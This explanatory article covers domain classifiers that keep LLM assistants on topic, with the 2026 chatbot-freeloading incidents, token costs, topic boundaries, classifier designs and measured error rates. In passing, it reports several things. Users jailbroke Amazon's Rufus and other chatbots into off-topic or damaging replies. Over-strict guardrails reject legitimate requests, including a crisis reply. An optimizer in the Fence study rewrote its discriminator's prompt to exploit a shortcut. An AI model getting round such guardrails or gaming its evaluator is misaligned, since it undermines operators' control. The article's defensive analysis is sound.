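# Using a separate domain classifier to keep a language model's outputs on topic

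## Confining a general language model to one subject

A domain classifier is a model that predicts whether a piece of text belongs to a given subject. Developers pair it with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which writes text in response to requests. The language model, or generator, can write about almost anything, but the product built on it usually has one purpose, such as helping people shop or answering their health questions. Developers use the classifier to detect responses that fall outside that purpose.

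According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), companies usually build a shopping assistant by starting with a general-purpose model, connecting it to search and ranking tools, and tuning it on the language of products and shoppers. The model can still answer questions about Python, poetry or tax law because none of these steps removes that ability. Operators also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation, but telling the model there to keep to its subject often fails.

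### The 2026 chatbot incidents

In the spring of 2026, many people shared pictures on social media of customer-service chatbots doing programming work for strangers. The most famous pictures showed restaurants' chatbots, and these are also the least reliable.

A post appeared to show Pepper, Chipotle's ordering bot, answering a coding question, and CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated it as real. Two weeks later, Chipotle's external communications manager, Sally Evans, told the trade publication CIO.com that the post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper neither uses generative AI nor can code. She did not reply when the reporter asked what Pepper does use, according to CIO.com's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026). In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported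 that one developer had reverse-engineered the protocol behind Pepper's chat and another had connected it to an open-source coding tool, after which Chipotle changed its product to shut them out. The image could still be fake, but this report conflicts with what Evans said about Pepper itself.

The McDonald's version of the story appeared about a month after Chipotle's and has less evidence to support it. Cheng, relying on reporting by Fast Company, recounts in *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake* that the company investigated internally and found no evidence that its bot had ever written Python for anyone. The screenshots and videos were probably fabricated. A company's investigation of itself isn't conclusive, but it is stronger evidence than a viral screenshot. Pignati (2026) still presents the story as fact in *McDonald's Chatbot*, a security vendor's blog post marked as updated in October.

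Amazon's case is much better documented. Its assistant Rufus, launched in 2024, was meant to recommend products and answer questions about them. CIO.com replicated results that users had posted, getting Rufus to write code for the Fibonacci sequence and a complete recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* described a user who had extracted a correct formula for a robotics problem. In the outlet's own test, Rufus explained the differences between the x86 and ARM processor architectures at the first request, but it broke off partway through an answer about whether the AI bubble would burst, and further attempts failed. Amazon has since retired Rufus; in May 2026, Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* reported that a new tool, Alexa for Shopping, was replacing it.

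The Fibonacci code and the robotics formula are more clearly off-topic than the chip comparison and the recipe. A Tom's Hardware reader objected that x86 and ARM chips are two types of product, which a shopping assistant should be able to compare. The recipe is also a doubtful case, since Amazon advertised Rufus with a picture of it recommending meals that take under fifteen minutes.

### What off-topic answers cost

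Model providers commonly charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO.com that a question about an order takes 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for a small Python program easily takes more than 2,000. A few such users can therefore weigh heavily on the bill. If 5% of sessions cost ten times as much as the rest, their share of total spending is

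(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.34

or about a third. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research gave a similar estimate in the same article: 5 to 8% of traffic could consume a quarter or more of the spending. Both analysts were illustrating how the arithmetic works, and neither offered a measured share from a real deployment. Deliberate attackers could go further and flood a pay-as-you-go service with expensive requests, which security people call a "denial of wallet" attack.

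How often this happens is in dispute. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has a free tier. Kale replied that free tiers run out quickly on complex work, whereas a customer-service bot often has no limit. Nader Henein of Gartner doubted that the cost matters, because most large organizations either pay a flat rate or run their own models. A column published the next day, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), suggested that operators might do best to ignore the freeloaders and focus on serving customers. Henein's point seems the most useful because operators can check how they are billed, and a company on a flat rate has much less reason to worry about the cost than one that pays per token.

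Embarrassment is a separate cost, and it does not depend on the contract. In 2024 the parcel firm DPD had to fix its chatbot after a customer got it to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. Then there is legal exposure. Air Canada argued in a small claims case that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, after the bot had promised a customer a discount that no longer existed, and the argument failed. CX Foundation lists both cases, along with a Chevrolet dealership whose bot a user tricked into agreeing to sell a car for one dollar. (The dealership did not honour the deal.)

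The Air Canada and Chevrolet answers were on topic. The airline's bot discussed fares and the car dealer's bot discussed the price of a car, so a classifier that checks only the subject would have accepted both. A topic check is relevant to liability in other cases, such as when a shopping assistant answers a question about drug doses.

### How a language model draws a response

A language model writes one token at a time. From the request and the text so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

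p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here z_i is the number for token i, and τ is the temperature, which the operator can set. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Suppose that a user asks a shopping assistant for a Python function, and that only three opening words have any real chance: "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here", with logits of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At a temperature of 0.5, they are 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02, because a lower temperature shifts probability towards the likeliest token. Every later draw depends on the opening word. For simplicity, assume that "Sorry" always leads to a refusal and the other two always lead to code. At a temperature of 1, the request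 then produces code 40% of the time. A user who sends it three times, in separate conversations, gets code at least once with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78.

This is why one person's screenshot and another person's failed attempt to reproduce it can both be genuine. It also makes tests like the one at Tom's Hardware hard to interpret. The writer had the impression that Rufus was tightening its guardrails as he probed it, and it may have been, but a run of refusals by chance would have looked much the same. An operator can remove most of the variation by setting the temperature close to zero, so that the software nearly always takes the most likely token. This does not help if the most likely token is one that begins an off-topic answer, such as "Sure".

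The probability of a whole response y to a request x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Any particular long response is usually very improbable, so the operator cares about the total probability of all off-topic responses, which was 0.4 in the example. A domain classifier can reduce that total among the responses that users see.

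### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

An operator cannot rely on a list of permitted answers. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that user input is unbounded and can include typos, dialect and unstated assumptions, and that a single request can have several correct answers. The operator therefore needs a way to judge text that nobody has seen before.

A classifier does this by giving each text a score, here between 0 and 1, with higher scores for texts that look more like the permitted subject. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the system accepts any text that scores at or above it and rejects the rest. Reading the score as a probability, as people often do, is safe only if someone has checked that reading against real cases. A score of 0.9 would then mean a 90% chance that the text is in-domain.

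The classifier can err by accepting an off-topic text or rejecting an in-domain one. The table below gives invented counts for 1,000 responses, of which 50 are off-topic.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Off-topic | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of off-topic texts that the classifier accepts, here 5/50, or 10%. The false rejection rate is the share of in-domain texts that it rejects, here 19/950, or 2%. The two rates have different denominators. In-domain texts are so much more common that they make up 19 of the 64 rejections, about 30%, even though the classifier rejects only 2% of them. Overall accuracy is of little use to an operator for the same reason. A classifier that accepted everything would be right 95% of the time, compared with 97.6% for this one.

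Raising the threshold lets fewer off-topic responses through but rejects more good ones. Suppose a stricter setting lets through only 2 of the 50 off-topic responses but rejects 57 of the 950 good ones. The miss rate falls to 4% and the false rejection rate rises to 6%. More than half of all rejected responses (57 out of 105) are now legitimate answers. The better setting depends on how much harm each error does. A retailer that loses a sale whenever its assistant refuses a sensible question may prefer the looser setting, but the operator of a health assistant might not.

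### One request through the system

A classifier can run on the user's request before the generator starts (an input check) or on the response before the user sees it (an output check). Many designs use both.

Suppose a customer says she is buying a laptop for a programming course and asks the assistant to write the Fibonacci function for her first assignment, so that she can see what the machine will have to run. The input check returns 0.74, since most of the message is about buying a laptop, and the request passes the threshold of 0.5. The generator samples a response containing a working function and a short explanation. The output check scores it 0.08 and rejects it. The system can then ask the generator for another response to the same request. The second response might recommend two laptops without writing the function, in which case it scores 0.93 and goes to the customer. If every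 attempt fails, up to a limit set by the operator, the system returns an abstention, which is a fixed message such as "I can only help with shopping questions."

The input check can also reject requests that have on-topic answers. "What can I make in fifteen minutes?" does not look much like a shopping query, but a good reply may be a list of groceries. An operator with only an input check would lose that reply if the request scored too low.

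The input check also saves computing money more directly than the output check. When it rejects a request, the operator pays only for one run of the classifier. By the time the output check rejects a response, such as a 2,000-token program, the operator has already paid to generate it, and a second attempt adds to the cost. The output check therefore protects the operator's reputation, but it saves computing money only if freeloaders stop coming back after getting nothing.

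Checks also take time. Gary Longsine, the chief executive of Intrinsic Security, told CIO.com that a second language model could review incoming queries reasonably well, but that this would use extra tokens and might add a delay. He said that running the review in parallel with the user's prompt would reduce the problem. It would, but the generator would start using tokens before the review finished. Delay is harder to avoid when checking outputs, because many assistants display text as they generate it, and a system that checks only finished responses has to hold everything back until the end. A system can instead check the partial text at intervals and stop when the score drops, but this leaves the user with an incomplete answer. Such a design could explain why Rufus broke off its reply about the AI bubble, but so could an ordinary fault.

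The output check usually needs the request as well as the response. Amazon gives "is this jacket machine washable?" as a typical question for Rufus. A correct reply might be "Yes, at 30 degrees", and no classifier could tell whether that was on topic without seeing the question.

Developers use a domain classifier in three ways: to reject finished responses (a veto), to steer the generator with its scores while the response is being written, and to train the generator using those scores as a signal.

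## Where the topic boundary lies

The operator has to decide which responses the product may give before using a classifier to block responses, steer the model or train it. A topic label such as "shopping" or "health" is enough for a product brief, but it does not specify how to handle a recipe, a greeting or a reply to someone in distress.

### Permitted, off-topic and forbidden text

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give an exact definition. They start from S, the set of every sequence of tokens that a generator could write. The operator picks out the permitted set T, for example all sentences that could sensibly occur in answers to health questions. Everything else is the complement T′, which is the off-topic text. Inside T′ they mark out a smaller forbidden set F, the text that the operator actively wants to prevent:

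F ⊂ T′, where T′ = S \ T

Off-topic text outside F, the set of forbidden texts, is harmless. The paper's example is a medical assistant that writes "The sky is blue" three times in a row. Two questions help to decide whether a text belongs in F: would anyone have a reason to try to get it, and could it hurt users, the operator or third parties? For a recipe for tax fraud, the answer to both is yes. A love poem hurts nobody, but users often ask for poems and each one uses computing time, so an operator may still forbid them. An operator on a flat-rate contract has less reason to do so.

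The choice between T′ and F changes both what the classifier must reject and its measured error. A classifier that separates T from T′ must reject everything outside the subject, including garbled text unlike anything in its training data. One that separates T from F can either accept or reject garbled text, so developers can concentrate on off-topic answers that people might want. Suppose 10 of the 50 off-topic responses in the earlier table were gibberish, and the classifier accepted 3 of those 10. Its miss rate would be 5/50 (10%) against T′ but 2/40 (5%) against F.

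Nobody can list F in full, so every test uses a sample of it. To test a medical assistant, Emde and colleagues used questions and answers on other subjects, such as geography. A good result on that sample is weaker evidence about other kinds of off-topic text, such as poems or Python code.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, instead define the boundary by the user's request, which is off-topic if it is "irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in the system prompt". Their classifier reads the system prompt along with the request, so one classifier can serve many products. For example, a request for a Python program is off-topic for a healthcare-policy bot but on topic for a programming tutor. They add that the off-topic label loses much of its meaning when the system prompt allows the bot to chat about anything.

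### Topic, task, harm and truth

Operators often want to restrict what an assistant does as well as what it talks about. In 2026 Tattle, an Indian civic-technology group, tested topic checks for two charities' chatbots, one of which advises students on science and engineering careers. Mathematics was a permitted subject for that chatbot, but one version of the boundary ruled out solving problems. A classifier that had only learned to recognise mathematics would accept a worked solution. To enforce a rule about tasks, developers need training examples that share a subject but differ in task.

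Rules about tasks and manner matter in practice. In *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), two experts wrote messages meant to derail a banking assistant, and a language model sorted the messages by the kind of instruction each one broke. Half broke a rule about permitted or prohibited subjects, and the rest broke rules about the conversation's order or tone, which a topic check does not cover. About 71% of the messages written by a language model broke a rule about subjects, so a test built only from generated messages would overstate how useful a topic check is.

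Whether a request is harmful is separate from whether it is on topic. A poem is harmless but off topic for a bank's assistant, while other requests are harmful but on topic. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) tested ChatInvent, an assistant at AstraZeneca that designs molecules. It refused a request for opioids stronger than fentanyl and another for chemical weapons, both of which stated a harmful purpose. But it processed all four neutrally worded requests for variants of controlled drugs and produced molecules for three. All six requests were on topic for an assistant that designs molecules, so a correct topic check would have allowed them.

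Staying on topic also doesn't make an answer true. "Antibiotics cure the flu," for example, is a false medical answer. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the small model behind their check may not distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. They say their method can "shush" a generator but probably can't align it.

### Allowlists, blocklists and both together

A topic boundary can be written as an allowlist of what the assistant may handle, a blocklist of what it must reject, or both. The sample configuration in OpenAI's developer documentation page *Off Topic Prompts* is a two-sentence allowlist that limits an online shop's assistant to customer support for orders, returns, shipping and products. An example in *Generative AI Security* (2024) restricts a bot to its company's products and also bans competitors' products, religion and politics.

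Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how Uber writes such lists for its customer-facing assistants. They argue that an allowlist alone tends to be too strict, because nobody can foresee every legitimate request. A blocklist mostly covers known attacks, so on its own it misses well-written requests for things outside the assistant's job. Combining the lists also simplifies maintenance. Each assistant has its own allowlist, but all of them share one blocklist of attack patterns, so engineers need to add a new attack only once.

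Uber's test results give this argument mixed support. A blocklist alone caught only 14.5% of off-topic messages. Adding a blocklist to a revised allowlist cut the share of bad messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the false rejection rate from 3.6% to 8.2%. Pal and colleagues conclude that the allowlist is sufficient, which may be too strong. They based the test's labels on the same allowlist that the guardrail used, which favours the allowlist. They also revised the allowlist after studying its errors, but do not report revising the blocklist. An operator who fears misses more than false rejections could reasonably prefer to use both lists.

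Uber drafts an allowlist by having a language model read the product requirements and the assistant's code, including its tools, data sources and system prompt. The model infers which kinds of request the assistant can serve. The first blocklist comes from known attacks and broad classes of off-topic request. Engineers then find overlapping entries and resolve the conflicts so that only one rule applies to any request.

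Tattle's experiments suggest that overlap between the in-scope and out-of-scope lists can make a classifier reject more legitimate messages. In one version of the careers bot's boundary, "resume building" was in scope and "creating CVs" was out of scope. The classifier rejected 35% of legitimate messages, up from 16% before Tattle added the out-of-scope list. When Tattle dropped the CV entry and revised some others, the rate fell to 20%. The test messages also changed between versions and never numbered more than 54, so the contradiction may explain only part of the difference.

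The wording of entries also matters. Tattle tested its original keywords against its final definitions and out-of-scope list on the same set of messages. The change raised the share of messages accepted by the classifier that were in scope from 65% to 91%, but it also raised the false rejection rate from 12% to 20%.

Uber revises its lists after drafting them. A new guardrail first runs in "shadow mode", judging live traffic without blocking anything, and engineers add legitimate requests that the draft missed. Later, a stronger model judges sampled interactions without access to the guardrail's decisions. People review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. Proposed changes go into a copy of the list, which engineers test on examples not used in the revision. A person must approve the new version before it goes live.

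Live traffic shows what users want from an assistant, but the company still has to decide what to offer. If thousands of shoppers ask Rufus for recipes, Amazon could take that as evidence that its allowlist is too narrow or that misuse is widespread.

### Borderline cases

Emde and colleagues describe a case where their own method might fail. A user asks a tax assistant how often a tax report is due, and it replies, "Once a year." Another user asks how often to shower and gets the same reply. The second answer is off-topic, but the method might accept both. It compares the response's probability under the generator with its probability under a guide model, a small model trained on in-domain text, and the guide model isn't given the request. The researchers suggest training the generator to repeat the subject, so that it would write "You should shower once a year", which the method is more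 likely to reject.

A response can be only partly on topic, as when a banking assistant explains an overdraft fee and then adds a pasta recipe. If the whole response gets a single label, the operator must either block all of it, including the explanation, or show all of it, including the recipe. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) instead assigns a topic to each token, so that a monitor can locate where the subject changes. An operator could then cut the recipe and keep the explanation.

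When each message gets a single label, the rule for labeling mixed messages can greatly change the reported error rate. Pal and colleagues tested messages that joined a legitimate request to an off-topic or malicious one, and the guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. Its false rejection rate is 3.6% if such messages are labeled as ones to block and 17.1% if they are labeled as ones to allow, even though its decisions are the same. Blocking seems right when the added part is an attempt to steal data, but harsh when a customer asks about a fee and then for a good lunch place nearby.

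**Greetings, refusals and clarifying questions.** "Hello, how can I help?" has no subject, so a strict reading of T would exclude it. A system that applied its output check to its fixed refusal, such as "I can only help with shopping questions", could reject that too. Refusals can also name the forbidden subject, as in "I can't help with tax fraud", which might mislead a classifier that relies on vocabulary. Assistants often need to ask clarifying questions. A sample system prompt from Sreedhar and colleagues tells an eye-exam booking assistant to ask about symptoms when a user is unsure which exam to have. The operator should explicitly include all three kinds of text in the permitted set and add them to the training data.

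A response can use an off-topic example to explain an in-domain point. A bank's assistant might explain compound interest with a population of rabbits that doubles every few months. This response belongs in T because the rabbits serve the explanation. Tattle's instructions to its classifier would probably exclude it, since they reject any message whose relevance is "weak, indirect, metaphorical, or ambiguous". Tattle wrote them for user messages, where a wrong rejection does less harm because the bot can ask the user to rephrase. Applied to responses, the same instructions would penalise good teaching. Accepting every such example would also cause problems, because a user can ask for compound interest explained as a complete Python program. One workable test is whether the answer would still address the request if the example were removed.

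Suppose a user of a billing assistant writes that they cannot pay the bill and no longer see the point of going on. A good reply acknowledges this and gives the number of a crisis line. Because that reply is not about billing, an output check could block it and send "I can only help with billing questions" instead. This would be the worst error in the catalogue, and a boundary drawn purely by subject makes it likely. Tattle's last out-of-scope list for the careers bot contained "personal feelings", which could well exclude a student in despair over exams. The eye-exam prompt handles the problem better because it instructs the assistant to put the user's safety first and refer them to a healthcare provider when necessary. An operator can write the same exception into any allowlist and run a separate check for signs of crisis before the topic check.

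The topic boundary is harder to place when a conversation changes subject gradually. Sreedhar and colleagues imagine a bot that has just confirmed a flight to Miami. A request for a good book is clearly off-topic. A request for the best beaches near Miami follows naturally from the booking, but the bot's task is only to book flights. They call such cases "highly subjective". A travel company might want its bot to answer, and can include such questions in its allowlist.

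### What the classifier has to see

Being on topic could be a property of the response alone, of the request and response together, or of the whole conversation. "Once a year", like the earlier reply about washing a jacket, rules out the first option. The same words are on topic in one case and off topic in the other, but a function f(y) of the response y gives them the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

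Adding the request x gives a function g(x, y), which can distinguish the tax question from the shower question but can fail in the same way on a follow-up question. Suppose one user has been discussing tax reports and another has been discussing showers, and each asks, "And how often?" The assistant replies "Once a year" to both. The request and response are identical, so only the earlier turns c show which answer is off-topic. The definition therefore needs a function h(c, x, y) and the operator's rules for the product.

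| Case | The least a classifier must see |
|---|---|
| A greeting or the fixed refusal | The response |
| "Once a year", after a complete question | The request and the response |
| "Once a year", after "And how often?" | The conversation |
| A clarifying question such as "Which one do you mean?" | Usually the conversation |
| Rabbits as an example of compound interest | The request and the response |
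| A crisis line's number from a billing assistant | The request, or the conversation if the distress appeared earlier |

An operator may still choose to give the classifier less context, because reading a long conversation takes more computation and exposes the classifier to text that a user may have written to mislead it. Emde and colleagues keep the request from their guide model for the latter reason, although the generator's side of the comparison still depends on the request. They accept the "Once a year" error in exchange for a mathematical guarantee that holds for every request. Uber's guardrail judges each message separately, and Pal and colleagues leave checks on whole conversations to future work. Judging messages separately is probably adequate for an assistant that mostly handles single, complete questions, but it is riskier for customer support, where people often send fragments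 such as "and the other one?" Sreedhar and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested became easier to draw off topic as conversations grew longer.

### How far people agree

Developers usually train and test a classifier on labels that people have assigned or checked, so disagreement among those people limits what any reported error rate can mean. Researchers commonly measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

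κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), two annotators sorted 100 requests into seven broad topics and agreed on 76% of them. The reported kappa of 0.72 implies a chance agreement of about 16%. The annotators had particular trouble with the category "Other". *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) reports a lower figure, 0.58, for topic labels on chat logs, where one conversation could have several labels.

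Those annotators named topics, whereas a domain classifier has to decide whether a text is in or out of the domain. For *ELOQ* (2024), pairs of annotators judged whether 216 questions were out of scope and agreed with a kappa above 0.75. Scope there meant only whether a given document contained the answer, which an annotator could check by reading the document.

Agreement was much lower in the AstraZeneca study. Five experts scored 30 of ChatInvent's outputs on four qualities, and they agreed least on "scope adherence". A version of kappa for more than two annotators ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 on the three qualities with the lowest agreement. Granqvist and colleagues attribute the disagreement over scope mainly to different readings of the instructions, which asked both whether the assistant had stayed within its scope and whether it had used its capabilities appropriately. Splitting that into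 two questions might have helped. The scope ratings therefore reflect more than topic, but an operator who writes a vague boundary can expect similar disagreement. One expert marked a single output as falling short on scope and another marked 13, so classifiers trained to imitate them would reject about 3% and 43% of such outputs, respectively.

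## How a domain classifier is built and how often it errs

Developers build domain classifiers in four main ways. The designs differ in how much training they need and how easily an operator can change the topic boundary later.

| Design | What it reads | What it outputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | The text and a set of reference texts | A similarity score | Keeping the reference texts up to date |
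| Fine-tuned encoder | The text, often with the system prompt | A probability | Labelled training examples |
| Small fine-tuned language model | The text, sometimes with written rules | A label, sometimes after written reasoning | Labelled examples and more computation per check |
| Large prompted model | The text and a written boundary | A label or a confidence score | Time and computation on every check |

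### Similarity to reference texts

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so a program can compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

A similarity score near 1 suggests that two texts are about the same thing, and a score near 0 suggests that they are unrelated. The developer collects reference texts on the permitted subject, and the system accepts a new text if it is similar enough to them. This design needs no training.

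*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers engineers' questions about European railway specifications. When a question arrives, the software searches the specifications for relevant passages, usually three, and adds them to the generator's prompt. The domain classifier uses the same passages as reference texts and rejects the question if its average cosine similarity to them is below 0.3. Otherwise the generator writes a response, which the classifier rejects if its average similarity to the passages is below 0.5. The team chose both thresholds after a testing phase but did not measure error rates.

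Averaging the similarity scores can penalise a narrow question. Suppose one passage answers the question exactly and has a similarity of 0.62, while the other two are loosely related and have 0.15 and 0.10. The average is 0.29, so the system rejects the question. A failed search has the same effect, because even an on-topic question has a low similarity to the wrong passages.

Testers of the first version reported that the refusal message sometimes appeared unnecessarily. The team then improved the search and rewrote the generator's prompt, removing an instruction to refuse questions unrelated to railways. The testers saw an improvement, but either change could explain it.

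Sometimes no threshold can separate the inputs a classifier should accept from those it should reject. *MemX* (2026), which describes a system that searches an AI assistant's stored memories, gives an example from a test of 24 queries. One valid query had a top similarity of 0.504, while a query with no matching memory had 0.621. Any threshold that accepts the valid query also accepts the other. The test is tiny and concerns memory search, but the same overlap can occur between in-domain and off-topic text. *MemX* suggests adding a model that processes the query and the document together.

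### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a language model that produces a numerical summary of a text instead of writing more text. Developers add a small final layer that turns the summary into a probability, then fine-tune the model, which means adjusting it on labelled examples.

Chua and colleagues built two versions of their off-topic check. The bi-encoder processes the system prompt and the user's request separately, then combines the two summaries to classify the request. It starts from an embedding model with only 33 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The cross-encoder reads the system prompt and the request as one text, so it can relate words in one to words in the other. Both took about 0.03 seconds per check on an Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre processor. The researchers recommend the bi-encoder for long system prompts and the cross-encoder for short ones.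 An operator can also run a fast embedding check on everything and use the cross-encoder only for uncertain cases.

### Language models as classifiers

Small language models can also learn the task from examples. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. One model's average score on tests with custom rules rose from 0.871 to 0.893 when its training data included conversations paired with lists of allowed and disallowed topics as well as ordinary safety data. A version that wrote only one sentence of reasoning scored 0.876, but an operator who pays per token may find the savings worth the lower score.

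A large model needs no fine-tuning, since the operator can describe the domain's boundary in its prompt. OpenAI's off-topic check sends the text and this description to a model such as GPT-5, which returns a confidence score. The sample configuration sets a threshold of 0.7, yet the sample result has a confidence of 0.85 and does not flag the text. The score may be the model's confidence in its verdict, whether that verdict is on topic or off topic. An operator should confirm what the score means before adjusting the threshold.

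Hosted models can be slow. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reports times for a different check in the same library, one that looks for actions unrelated to the user's request. The median time ranged from about 1.2 seconds with a small model to 4.0 seconds with GPT-5. An off-topic check would probably take about as long, and checking both the request and the response would add that delay twice.

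Pal and colleagues compared several designs at Uber and chose a prompted model. Embeddings were fastest but classified poorly, and someone had to maintain examples for every assistant. A fine-tuned classifier did well on the assistants in its training data but less well on new ones or when a topic boundary changed. With a prompted model, engineers can change the boundary by editing a list.

Uber wanted 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds, which hosted models could not reliably do, so it ran an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on its own servers. The model has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, and it answers with a single token, allow or block. About 93% of its input is identical from one request to the next, so the system can process that part once and reuse the result. In load tests on one processor, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and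 90% finished within about 61 milliseconds. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application.

Other models in Uber's comparison were stricter than the chosen model. Qwen3-8B, for example, let through none of the generic off-topic requests, while the chosen model let through 5%. But Qwen3-8B also blocked 7 to 15% of legitimate requests, compared with at most 1% for the chosen model.

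### Making up the missing examples

Developers who train a domain classifier usually lack off-topic examples. Before launch there are no users to supply them, and after launch off-topic messages are still rare. If 2% of messages are off-topic, someone has to read about 12,500 to find 250, and those 250 will include only what users have tried so far.

Chua and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, write the examples. They first described the problem, including awkward cases such as very short or multilingual requests. They then told the model to invent system prompts for many products, with on-topic and off-topic requests for each. To get variety, they changed the subject, style and length, inserted random words into the instructions and adjusted the temperature. This produced more than two million pairs of system prompts and requests, though their experiments mostly used a much smaller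 subset.

A classifier trained this way may partly learn how GPT-4o writes. The cross-encoder detected 99% of off-topic requests written by GPT-4o and 94% of those written by another model, Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers then paired three collections of harmful requests from other projects with random system prompts, which made the requests off-topic. The cross-encoder detected only 74 to 83% of these. The bi-encoder did slightly worse on GPT-4o's requests but detected 86 to 99% of the harmful ones. A developer who compared the two only on GPT-4o's requests would have chosen the cross-encoder, despite its lower detection rate on the harmful requests.

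Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, tried to make invented examples more realistic. Their method, developed at JPMorgan Chase, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. *Fence* uses prompted language models instead:

1. One model receives some real, legitimate queries and a description of the boundary, and writes queries that break it.
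2. A second model, the discriminator, receives a real query and an invented one, decides which is which and explains why.
3. An optimizer uses the explanations to rewrite the first model's prompt, keeping features that fooled the discriminator and removing those that gave the fakes away.
4. The cycle repeats until it reaches a set limit or the optimizer finds little left to improve.

The discriminator classifies queries only as real or synthetic. The researchers then train a separate model, the domain classifier, on the finished examples.

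At first the optimizer could rewrite the discriminator's prompt too. In one revision, it changed the prompt so that the discriminator looked for harmful content. This was a shortcut for telling invented queries from real ones, because all the invented queries broke the rules and none of the real ones did. The researchers then kept the discriminator's prompt fixed.

The domain classifier could learn a similar shortcut. Its training and validation data combined real legitimate queries with invented off-topic ones, so it could learn to reject any query that looked invented, whatever the subject. More realistic invented queries make this shortcut less useful, but some may end up on topic, since that is an easy way to pass as real and the discriminator does not check for it.

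A remedy from safety research is to write examples in pairs. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a system that generates each risky example with a harmless one that shares its surface features. For a shopping assistant, a developer could pair "write a Python function" with "which laptop is best for Python?" A classifier that relied only on the word "Python" would get one of them wrong.

### Measured error rates

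Chua and colleagues used 17,201 synthetic requests for their main test. Lakara and colleagues used 200 real queries to a bank's cash-management chatbot, and Pal and colleagues used 2,000 mostly synthetic messages for four assistants. The three groups reported different measures, so the table gives all results as detection rates (one minus the miss rate) and false rejection rates. Values marked "about" are estimated from the published scores.

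| Classifier | Test | Off-topic texts detected | Legitimate texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 17,201 synthetic requests | 42% | about 1% |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 17,201 synthetic requests | 95% | about 1% |
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 17,201 synthetic requests | 99% | about 1% |
| Prompted GPT-4o mini | 17,201 synthetic requests | 99% | about 5% |
| Gemma-3-1B fine-tuned with Fence | 200 real queries | about 47% | about 15% |
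| Prompted GPT-5.2 | 200 real queries | about 4% | about 8% |
| Prompted Qwen3-30B-A3B, general description | 2,000 messages | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Prompted Qwen3-30B-A3B, revised allowlist | 2,000 messages | 93.5% | 3.6% |

Embedding similarity did poorly partly because of its threshold. It rejected hardly any legitimate requests, so a stricter threshold would have detected more off-topic ones. ROC-AUC avoids this problem by covering all thresholds. It is the probability that the classifier rates a random off-topic text as more off-topic than a random legitimate one. Embedding similarity scored 0.89 and both fine-tuned encoders scored 0.99, so the encoders were still better.

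**Fence.** The results on real queries are much worse than those on synthetic ones. Lakara and colleagues mainly report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to in-domain and off-topic texts. For each class, F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts texts correctly assigned to the class, FP those wrongly assigned to it and FN those wrongly left out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two values. The Fence classifier scored 0.66, compared with 0.45 for prompted GPT-5.2. The same small model scored only 0.45 when its training queries came from a single pass without the discriminator's feedback, so the feedback seems to have helped.

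Even so, few operators would want to use this classifier. Of the 200 test queries, 154 were legitimate and 46 were off-topic, so a program that accepted every query would have an accuracy of 0.77, slightly above Fence's 0.76. Judging from its two scores, Fence missed about half of the off-topic queries and rejected roughly one legitimate query in seven. Because the off-topic sample is so small, Fence's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-fifths.

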